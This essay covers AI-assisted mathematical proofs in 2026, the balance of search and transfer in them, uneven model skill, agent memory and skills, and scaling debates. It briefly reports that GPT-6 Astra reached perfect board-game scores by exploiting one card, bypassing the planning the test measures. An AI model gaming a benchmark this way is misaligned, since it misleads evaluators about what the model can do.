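The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, concerns rules made of polynomials, such as the one that turns each pair of numbers (x, y) into (x + y², y). Another polynomial rule, (x − y², y), undoes this one. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. If polynomials can undo a polynomial rule, its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, which in this example is 1. The conjecture states that, conversely, polynomials can undo any polynomial rule whose determinant is a nonzero constant.

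In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the conjecture, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Checking it takes only routine algebra to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the rule impossible to undo.

In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg describes the counterexample as just what he would expect of AI. He argues that machines can easily check all the polynomials there are, which people can't do, and that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing".

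Blumberg has a point that one counterexample explains little, since a formula may break a rule without showing why, as a proof usually would. But the ability to check more polynomials can't be the whole explanation for the discovery. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most five, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 candidates, too many for any computer to check. Mathematicians had also had computers for most of the time since 1939. Alpöge and Claude must have narrowed the search a great deal. Alpöge's announcement contained little more than the formula, so outsiders couldn't tell how many candidates had failed or where the useful restrictions came from.

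### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed on the open Millennium problems earlier in 2026, though OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power might change this.

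On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had found a breakdown in a fluid pushed by an outside force. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working with tools, spent 88 hours on the problem, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. They produced around 130 billion tokens (words or word fragments), which would cost an estimated $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

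The proof also came as a Lean program, which Lean accepted, and mathematicians generally believe the result. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans" and did not separate the important parts from the routine ones. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Until then, the method will be hard to apply elsewhere.

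It is also unclear how much of the approach was new. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been nearing a solution with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster suspects that the company, or its agents, knew about his approach, while OpenAI denies that it used the pair's prompts or proofs. A hint about which approach works would have saved a lot of search, so the dispute affects what the result shows about the model as well as who deserves credit. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own.

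### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates the count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting primes up to any number is not much larger than the square root of that number. For a trillion, it guarantees an error of at most about 1.1 million.

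Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. He proposed that whenever the function equals zero, the input is either a negative even integer or has a real part of 1/2.

In an earlier attempt in August, an Anthropic employee without special training in mathematics asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. According to RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, the model worked for a day and a half with 60 subagents, tried 650 ideas and produced 31 million tokens. It did not find a proof, but Anthropic reported that the model improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

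On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in that proof. He told Hindustan Times that the proof used things people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

Alpöge's work with Claude lasted from 6 October to 16 November, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. It began with an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement for a setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His proof relies on multiplicity, which is the number of times a polynomial has the same zero. For example, (x − 2)³ has the zero 2 three times, which can be detected by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians could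 not directly copy the argument.

The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between functions with different kinds of symmetry. According to Alpöge's account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered the project toward a case that resembled a simpler one where two new ideas already worked. Claude then proposed that the chain needed about √X transformations for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted in a footnote that he was no expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense.

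### How far people have checked it

Alpöge published the proof only as a Lean program of about 17 million lines. Lean checks every step with a small piece of code called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written separate kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

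*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that in one of the independent checks, all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two separate kernels found no errors. On 21 November, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

A kernel can check that a program proves the statement at the top of the file, but it cannot check that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. CzechCrunch reports that reviewers had recently found such flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. In this case, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib and found that the two statements matched.

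Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the program to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Six kernels accepted the shorter version. A reduction this large suggests that much of the original was clutter from how it was produced. AFP's *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, who doubted that any human was about to find this proof but expected simpler ones to follow.

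Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen technical statements without proving them. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human fully understood the proof yet. In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. There is very little doubt left that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians can't yet say whether the method will help with other problems.

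### The missing failures

Readers can't tell from any of these announcements how often AI fails at research mathematics. Suppose one company tries 1,000 open problems with a model that has a 0.5 percent chance of solving each, and another tries ten with a model that has a 50 percent chance. Both can expect to announce five solutions, although the second model is a hundred times as likely to solve a given problem.

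Choosing unsolved problems in advance makes it possible to track AI's failures as well as its successes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI models, has a list of such problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which draws on major unsolved questions. Before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, The Decoder reported that Epoch had recently announced the second solution to a problem on the list. AI had not yet solved any problem in the two hardest categories, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough".

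This fits the experiments on repeated sampling, in which the easiest problems were solved first. But a count of solved problems leaves out the number of attempts and their cost, so it can't show how much search each solution took.

In September, OpenAI set its model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. NPR puts the total at 300 billion tokens, at a likely cost of $15 million to $20 million, so well over half went to work other than the Navier–Stokes proof. In October, the company released 706 results at once, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as significant. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model failed to solve.

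Some successes did not take thousands of tries. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on each. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but Gowers had chosen the problems for his own research before he knew whether a model could solve them.

### Transfer, or fast search through a large library

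The table sets the main cases side by side. A dash means that the announcements and reports described above do not settle the question.

| Result | Attempts or cost | What checked it | Key tool from another field? | Have people reused the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set (FunSearch) | About a million samples | A short program | No | Yes, a symmetry on a related problem |
| Primitive sets | One successful chatbot session | Mathematicians | Yes, but a nearby one | Simple enough to reuse |
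| Unit distances | – | Mathematicians | Yes, algebraic number theory | Yes, within a week |
| Jacobian conjecture | – | Routine algebra | – | – |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 agents, $6–10 million | Lean | – | Not yet |
| Riemann hypothesis | Six weeks with a mathematician | Lean | Yes, several | Not yet |

On one reading, borrowing these methods is a demanding kind of transfer. Before the Riemann proof, Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. Finding a connection requires someone to see that two problems share a structure despite their different vocabulary. The borrowed method then usually needs changes, as Stepanov's did.

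The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure connections between fields of mathematics in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields by his measure, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. Three of the other proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem, came from humans.

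This evidence is suggestive at best. Zador is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results. He also had only two AI proofs to compare. A proof may touch more fields only because more of its background had to be built from scratch.

Zador favors the other reading and likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, with arguments in place of chess moves. On this view, every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree. A human expert might know two or three fields well enough to try their tools, while an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all those fields at once. The model's advantage would then be how much literature it can draw on and how fast it can search it.

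A rough calculation shows that the search can't be blind, however fast it is. Suppose the library contains 100,000 tools and a proof needs the right three in the right order. That gives about 10^15 combinations, not counting the work of figuring out how to apply them. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis covered 650 ideas, at about 48,000 tokens each. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would be enough for about 2.7 million ideas, fewer than one for every 300 million combinations.

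The models therefore had strong heuristics for deciding which tools might fit, and because they learned these from earlier mathematics, using them on a new problem counts as transfer. The same proof can involve both transfer and search. How good the heuristics are remains in dispute, and knowing the number of failed ideas per success would do much to settle it. A model that finds the right connection among its first ten ideas relies mainly on recognition, while one that needs a million ideas and a Lean kernel to reject the rest relies mainly on search.

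A more direct test would use the unit distance proof. Human researchers needed only this one example of the technique to apply it to another conjecture. An experimenter could give the proof to a model whose training ended before May 2026 and compare how many attempts it needs on the second conjecture with how many an identical model needs without the proof. The difference would measure how much the model can carry over from a single new idea.

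A proof's readability is separate from how it was found. An unreadable proof may rest on a deep connection that nobody has yet identified, and a search may produce a simple proof only after many thousands of attempts.

Chollet's question of who did the transfer also applies to the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose Stepanov's argument as the model and found the simpler situation to imitate, and Claude worked out how to make the imitation succeed. The August attempt, which no mathematician directed, ended without a proof. The two attempts also differed in length and perhaps in the version of Claude, so comparing them can't show how much Alpöge's guidance mattered.

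## Uneven skill and repeated work in deployed models and agents

Models that can help prove theorems are much weaker at some ordinary tasks. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by VentureBeat, noted that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time. An AI agent may also solve a problem one day and have to solve it from scratch the next. The uneven skill looks like poor transfer and the repeated work looks like needless search, but both could have other explanations.

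### Hours in one field, minutes in another

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, a model's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + 1.8^n)

where n is the number of times one must double the horizon to reach the length of the task. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes therefore completes about 36 percent of 200-minute tasks.

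METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine existing benchmarks. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate websites and desktop programs. In contrast, a person who can work through a two-hour programming problem can usually also book a hotel room online. By the formula above, a model with a two-minute horizon would complete less than 4 percent of 100-minute tasks.

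Part of this gap may have had little to do with reasoning. OSWorld's developers attributed 75 percent of failures on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking errors might not explain the equally poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents could read a page's structure as text.

The computer-use horizon was also doubling about as fast as the others, which put it roughly two years behind. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model leads the field in computer use, so developers have worked on this weakness since. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in mathematics and programming.

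METR warned that these estimates were noisy, partly because many of the benchmarks lacked measured human completion times. The benchmarks also barely covered the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

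A November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis also found large differences between fields. The firm gave leading models tasks in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. One task required the model to search about 2,000 files for the facts behind the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12 percent overall, while nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Each field counts equally, so if the best model also scored zero in those two, it averaged about 15 percent in the other nine.

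The zeros don't show how close the models came, or whether they lacked knowledge of finance or failed to find the right files. Safety filters also lowered certain models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, so some differences in scores don't reflect ability.

Records of everyday use are even harder to compare, because users choose the tasks. If people ask a model to write entire programs but trust it only to correct spelling in contracts, it may succeed 90 percent of the time at both and still be far better at programming than at legal work.

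### Why scores rise together

Despite these gaps, models that outperform others in one field usually do so in the rest. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

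Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that connects this number to test scores:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, a mathematics test (D = 140) and a contracts test (D = 170), with α = 0.1 for both.

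| Model | Capability | Mathematics | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 140 | 50% | 5% |
| Newer | 150 | 73% | 12% |
| Newest | 160 | 88% | 27% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, and one number per model, the common factor, predicts every score exactly. Yet each model does far worse on contracts than on mathematics. The common factor describes how the models differ from one another, while the gap between the two fields is included in the difficulty assigned to each test. The table does not show whether people would also find the contracts test harder. METR's comparison can show this because it measures tasks by how long they take people.

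The table also doesn't show that learning mathematics helped any model with contracts. The scores would rise together even if neither kind of practice helped with the other, as long as developers gave each new model more practice in both fields. Detecting transfer would require a comparison with a copy trained without the mathematics practice.

The wide range of model release dates also strengthens the correlations. Epoch's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

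Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds, through statistical analysis, that a single component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The article offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

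The analysis also found a second, much weaker component. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The article counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component was borderline significant and other studies disagree on the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three and another that found one.

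### Paying for practice, field by field

Developers spend a great deal on giving models practice in particular fields. Their main tool is the reinforcement learning environment, a setting, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can act and see the results. Each environment comes with tasks. Each task has an instruction, such as "make a table of revenue by region", and a grader that scores the outcome, in this case by comparing the table with a correct one.

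Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create, and one company estimates that a training run also uses about $2,400 of computing on each task. SemiAnalysis estimates that a replica website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

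In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that the work needed to teach language models specialized skills shows the limits of their generality. Text from the public web made these models far more general than earlier systems, but developers have now used nearly all of it. To make a model good at a niche in healthcare or finance, they may have to collect and clean a large amount of specialized data. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many environments in which it practices a narrow set of tasks. People can handle a much wider range of tasks after far less reading and practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also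 said that models generalize much worse than people.

Ng's comparison with people is stronger evidence of limited transfer than the spending is. A developer might buy practice in accounting even if practice in other fields had already taught the model most of what it needed, because customers will pay for small gains in reliability. Similarly, medical schools teach surgery and psychiatry separately, but this doesn't show that doctors can't transfer anything from one to the other.

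Broad coverage may also produce general skill. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained on many kinds of checkable task spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. If broad coverage does produce general skill, each new field should need less practice than the one before. For example, if a model needed 10,000 tasks to reach a certain standard in the first field but only 500 in the fiftieth, it would have learned something general. If it still needed 10,000, it would have learned fifty separate skills. The companies have not published figures like these.

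In the interviews, one founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A researcher said that tasks should be similar and draw on common skills, which suggests that developers expect transfer mainly between related tasks. These are impressions rather than measurements, and they come from people who make or buy environments.

Because the market for training environments is secretive, outsiders can rarely tell whether a task is new to a model. Sellers charge four to five times as much for an exclusive environment, and some developers build their own partly to keep their training priorities confidential. When a new model does well with accounting software, it may have transferred its skill from other programs or practiced on a copy of that software.

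### Meeting the same bug twice

Since use does not normally change a model's parameters, an agent loses what it has worked out unless the harness stores it.

Suppose a program can't read the first column of a data file because the file begins with an invisible character. An agent changes something and runs the program's tests. Each attempt has a one in eight chance of fixing the problem, so the agent needs eight attempts on average. A month later, it encounters the same symptom in another project. The table shows the average number of attempts in four cases.

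| What the agent has stored | First project | Second project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| The right fix, which it finds at once | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The right fix, which it never finds | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A fix that does not apply | 8 | 11 | 19 |

In the last case, the second file has a different fault, and the agent wastes three attempts on the old fix before starting over.

If every stored fix that doesn't apply wastes three attempts, consulting stored fixes saves work only when they are right more than 30 percent of the time. If the tests let the agent reject a bad fix after one attempt, that threshold falls to 12.5 percent. A good verifier therefore makes stored fixes less risky to try, and it also reduces the work of searching.

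The waste grows with the number of users. A thousand agents that meet this bug separately will make about 8,000 attempts. If the first could pass its fix to all the others, the total would be about 1,007.

### Summaries and longer contexts

The simplest remedy is to let the model see more of its earlier work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long tasks the harness summarizes older text. ARC Prize found that this summarizing, called compaction, greatly raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games when combined with keeping the model's earlier reasoning.

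But a summary may leave out what the agent needs later. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose the reason a fix failed or the details of how a component works. In its Codex software, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

Keeping more text in context does not always improve a model's performance. Epoch AI had five models play a long board game, with the harness summarizing the history either after 250,000 tokens or when the context window was about 90 percent full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier summaries, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

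### Skills written by people and by agents

A second remedy is to keep a library of reusable skills. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, played Minecraft by writing small programs. It stored each program that worked, along with a description, and could call it from longer programs, much as Schmidhuber's solver had reused its earlier solutions.

Today's agent skills are usually folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills, though the same skill may appear in more than one source. They also tested whether skills help, using 87 tasks from eight fields and 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination tried every task three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. These skills explained how to approach a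 type of problem but did not contain the answer to the task.

With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. One small model, MiniMax M2.7, scored 34.9 percent with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 scored without them. Success rose most, from 1.9 to 94.4 percent, on a task that involved replaying stored computations.

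The gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which covered programming and mathematics well but specialized scientific procedures poorly. However, without skills the models did slightly better in natural science than in software engineering, so the skills did not help most where the models were weakest. The science tasks may have depended more on a few details that were easy to write down.

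Knowledge stored in files sometimes hurt performance, which is a form of negative transfer. Success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task had 54 trials under each condition, so the largest drop amounts to four trials and could be chance. But the researchers read the records of these failures and found plausible causes. Some skills gave the agent a needlessly elaborate procedure, some replaced a better approach it would have used by itself, and some led it to use software it couldn't debug.

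*SoK* (2026) reports more serious harm on an earlier edition of the test, where skills lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. The harm was greatest where models already did well and the skills contained conflicting advice.

Gains were also smaller where the advice was most extensive. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points on average, while tasks with four or more gained about 10. Skills of compact or standard length added around 20 points, and the most comprehensive ones added less than one. Different tasks had different skills, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this.

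Agents did badly when they had to write the skills themselves. In a separate test of three combinations, the agent first wrote a set of skills and then tried the task with only those skills. Its success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills written by people raised it by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes writing the skills took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent stated wrong advice confidently.

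The agents in this test wrote their advice before solving anything, so they had no tested solution to record. The result shows that a model gains little from writing down information it already has. It counts less against agents that learn from experience. Voyager stored a program only after it had worked, and the agent with the invisible character would also record a solution only after it had worked.

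Agents benefit less from skills when they have to choose and find them themselves. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on the same 84 tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The agents first had to load the relevant skills, then could decide whether to load them, and later had to search a collection of 34,000. Their performance dropped substantially as the conditions became more realistic. When the collection no longer contained the skills written for these tasks, the agents struggled to adapt more general ones, and their results were close to those with no skills.

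Agents thus face the problem that Schmidhuber expected a growing store of solutions to cause. These agents also had trouble adapting general skills to particular tasks, which is the part of reuse that most resembles transfer.

### Learning a board game from notes

Epoch AI designed a test of whether agents can learn from their own experience. The agents repeatedly play the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. They are allowed to take notes, and they know that only their last few games count.

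Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed flat over 10 or even 30 games. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started out better. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which uses up the player's cards. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and a player choosing moves at random takes 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1.

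The agents also searched too little. Before each game, the player builds a deck of cards, and the best deck may allow a score twice as high as the worst. Most of the agents' games were set aside for learning, so they could have tried many decks without penalty. Some used the same type of deck every time, and a brute-force search would have served them better.

With a guide by an experienced player, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that they had trouble using good advice as well as producing it. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

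Epoch then changed the measurement to isolate learning. It compared an agent's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it had only two games. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. An outside audit that month found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The models' parameters had not changed between games, so the improvement had to come from notes and summaries.

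These gains are within one game, so they show learning from experience but not transfer to another domain. They are also small compared with the differences between successive models. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported in October that leading models now win more than 90 percent of their games of Slay the Spire and its sequel on the easiest setting, although models from a few months earlier could barely win.

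GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting a single powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering what it could do. The best human player had also used it, but Epoch has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning the test is meant to measure.

### Putting experience into the parameters

The third remedy is continued training, which changes the model's parameters. The agent then doesn't have to find the right note, and a lesson can affect tasks that nobody thought to connect with it. This also makes mistakes harder to undo than a bad note, which a user can delete. A bad lesson may affect unrelated work, as happened when models that learned to imitate mathematics solutions became worse at following instructions.

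Li and colleagues point out that training a separate model for every field is expensive and makes each model less general. Training one for every customer would be harder still, because the developer would have to store and check each version. A shared model avoids this, but it could reveal one customer's private solution to another.

Developers carry experience forward from one model to the next. SemiAnalysis reports that they keep records of earlier runs in training environments and reuse them in later training. According to Barber and Denain, companies such as Cursor, which makes programming software, can also turn user data into new training tasks. As a result, next year's model may need only one attempt to fix a bug that thousands of agents solve separately this year.

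## Whether more powerful systems will keep these limits

If developers keep training new models on what earlier searches found, each generation should need less search on familiar kinds of problem. It is less clear whether models will also get better at learning unfamiliar things. The debate about future models rests on trends and on the arguments of a few researchers. Several of them made predictions before the 2026 results, so their record so far can be checked.

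### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees nothing wrong with relying on computation. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed the same course. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress stalled and a more general method that used far more computation overtook them. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation.

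Sutton argues that researchers plan for the computers they have. If the price of computation halves every two years, a researcher can afford about a thousand times as much after twenty years, and a method that can't use the extra computation falls behind. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is available.

Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against relying on knowledge that people write into a program, not knowledge that the program learns. AlphaZero fits the lesson as well as Deep Blue does, although it searched far fewer positions, because it learned from its own games which ones to look at. The lesson therefore implies that future systems, rather than their developers, will come up with the heuristics. It doesn't imply that those systems will search more for each answer.

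Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about neural networks, objects that Sutton's own examples relied more on human knowledge than they appear to. Deep Blue evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many of them from chess experts. One rule gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture might open the file. Deep Blue's developers considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. A researcher can't use a claim about what wins "ultimately" to predict what will win in the next five years.

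Nielsen's strongest example against Sutton is factoring, which means splitting a whole number into primes. Trying every possible divisor of a 100-digit number could take 10^50 divisions. If computers doubled in speed every two years for fifty years, this would become only about 34 million times faster, which is still far too slow. Methods based on number theory can factor such a number on an ordinary computer within hours, because human understanding removed almost all of the search. But models now prove new theorems in number theory, so in time they may supply such insights themselves, and factoring would then support Sutton's view too.

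### Chollet's forecast before and after Astra

François Chollet has long argued that scaling makes a system more skilled but not more efficient at learning. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, published before GPT-6 Astra, he says the focus on ever-larger models obscured the difference between memorized skill and general intelligence. He expected progress to come from systems that work out their own solutions to new problems, much as a programmer does. Early results on his puzzles supported him, as much larger base models scored little better.

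In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, he committed to a test of his view. He said any rapid improvement would be real progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

The improvement came within months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's release, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

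Astra needed about half as many moves as the typical successful person in these games, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that newer models gain only skill. But Chollet's definition discounts skill that comes from earlier practice, and if Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, that would partly explain its low move counts. Outsiders don't know what it practised on. Chollet changed his forecast anyway, so he presumably doesn't think practice fully explains the result.

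Nobody at his foundation claims the question is settled. TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of language models, is impressed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model wrote down explicit rules for each game and planned with them, an approach he has recommended for nearly a decade. He thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and suspects Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks and do best where a verifier exists. The low scores in SemiAnalysis's test of long professional tasks partly support his suspicion.

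### Learning like a person

Ilya Sutskever says current models generalize "dramatically worse than people". In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find, plus generated variations.

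He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with published tests in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness. A model that excels at programming contests may still introduce a new bug while fixing another, then bring back the original when it fixes the new one.

Sutskever accepts that people learn vision and movement quickly because evolution gave them a head start. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because she has been recognizing cars since she was small. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than AI systems do.

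He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform the models, but he does not consider the limit permanent. He argues that people prove better learning is possible, unless neurons do much more computation than researchers think. He has ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them.

Sutskever discussed one improvement, the value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing can learn from the mistake at once, without finishing the game. Patel pointed out that this may be harder in programming, where a wrong idea can lead to the right one. Sutskever expects value functions to work there too, but he thinks they only save time, because models could learn the same things more slowly without them.

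Some of the evidence since then doesn't fit his view well. Between July and October 2026, leading models began to improve with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. This is fast progress in learning from experience, though only within a single game. The two-student comparison can also explain Astra's success at new puzzle games, since a student with 10,000 hours of practice at them would pick up another one quickly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need tasks unlike anything in the training and a record of what the training contained.

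A harsher version of this criticism is that a large stock of slowly learned skills isn't general intelligence at all, because real skills have to adapt. A program that never changes may beat a champion in a five-game match, but over a hundred games the champion can study its weaknesses. Many skills, such as psychotherapy and private business negotiation, also leave few transcripts, so a learner that needs thousands of times as much data as a person could never get enough.

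In 2026, models produced new and correct ideas in mathematics. As recently as late 2025, people who held this view could still ask why models that had read almost everything had never produced one. The argument about missing data has held up better, because psychotherapy lacks the enormous literature and reliable verifiers that mathematics has.

### One bit per attempt

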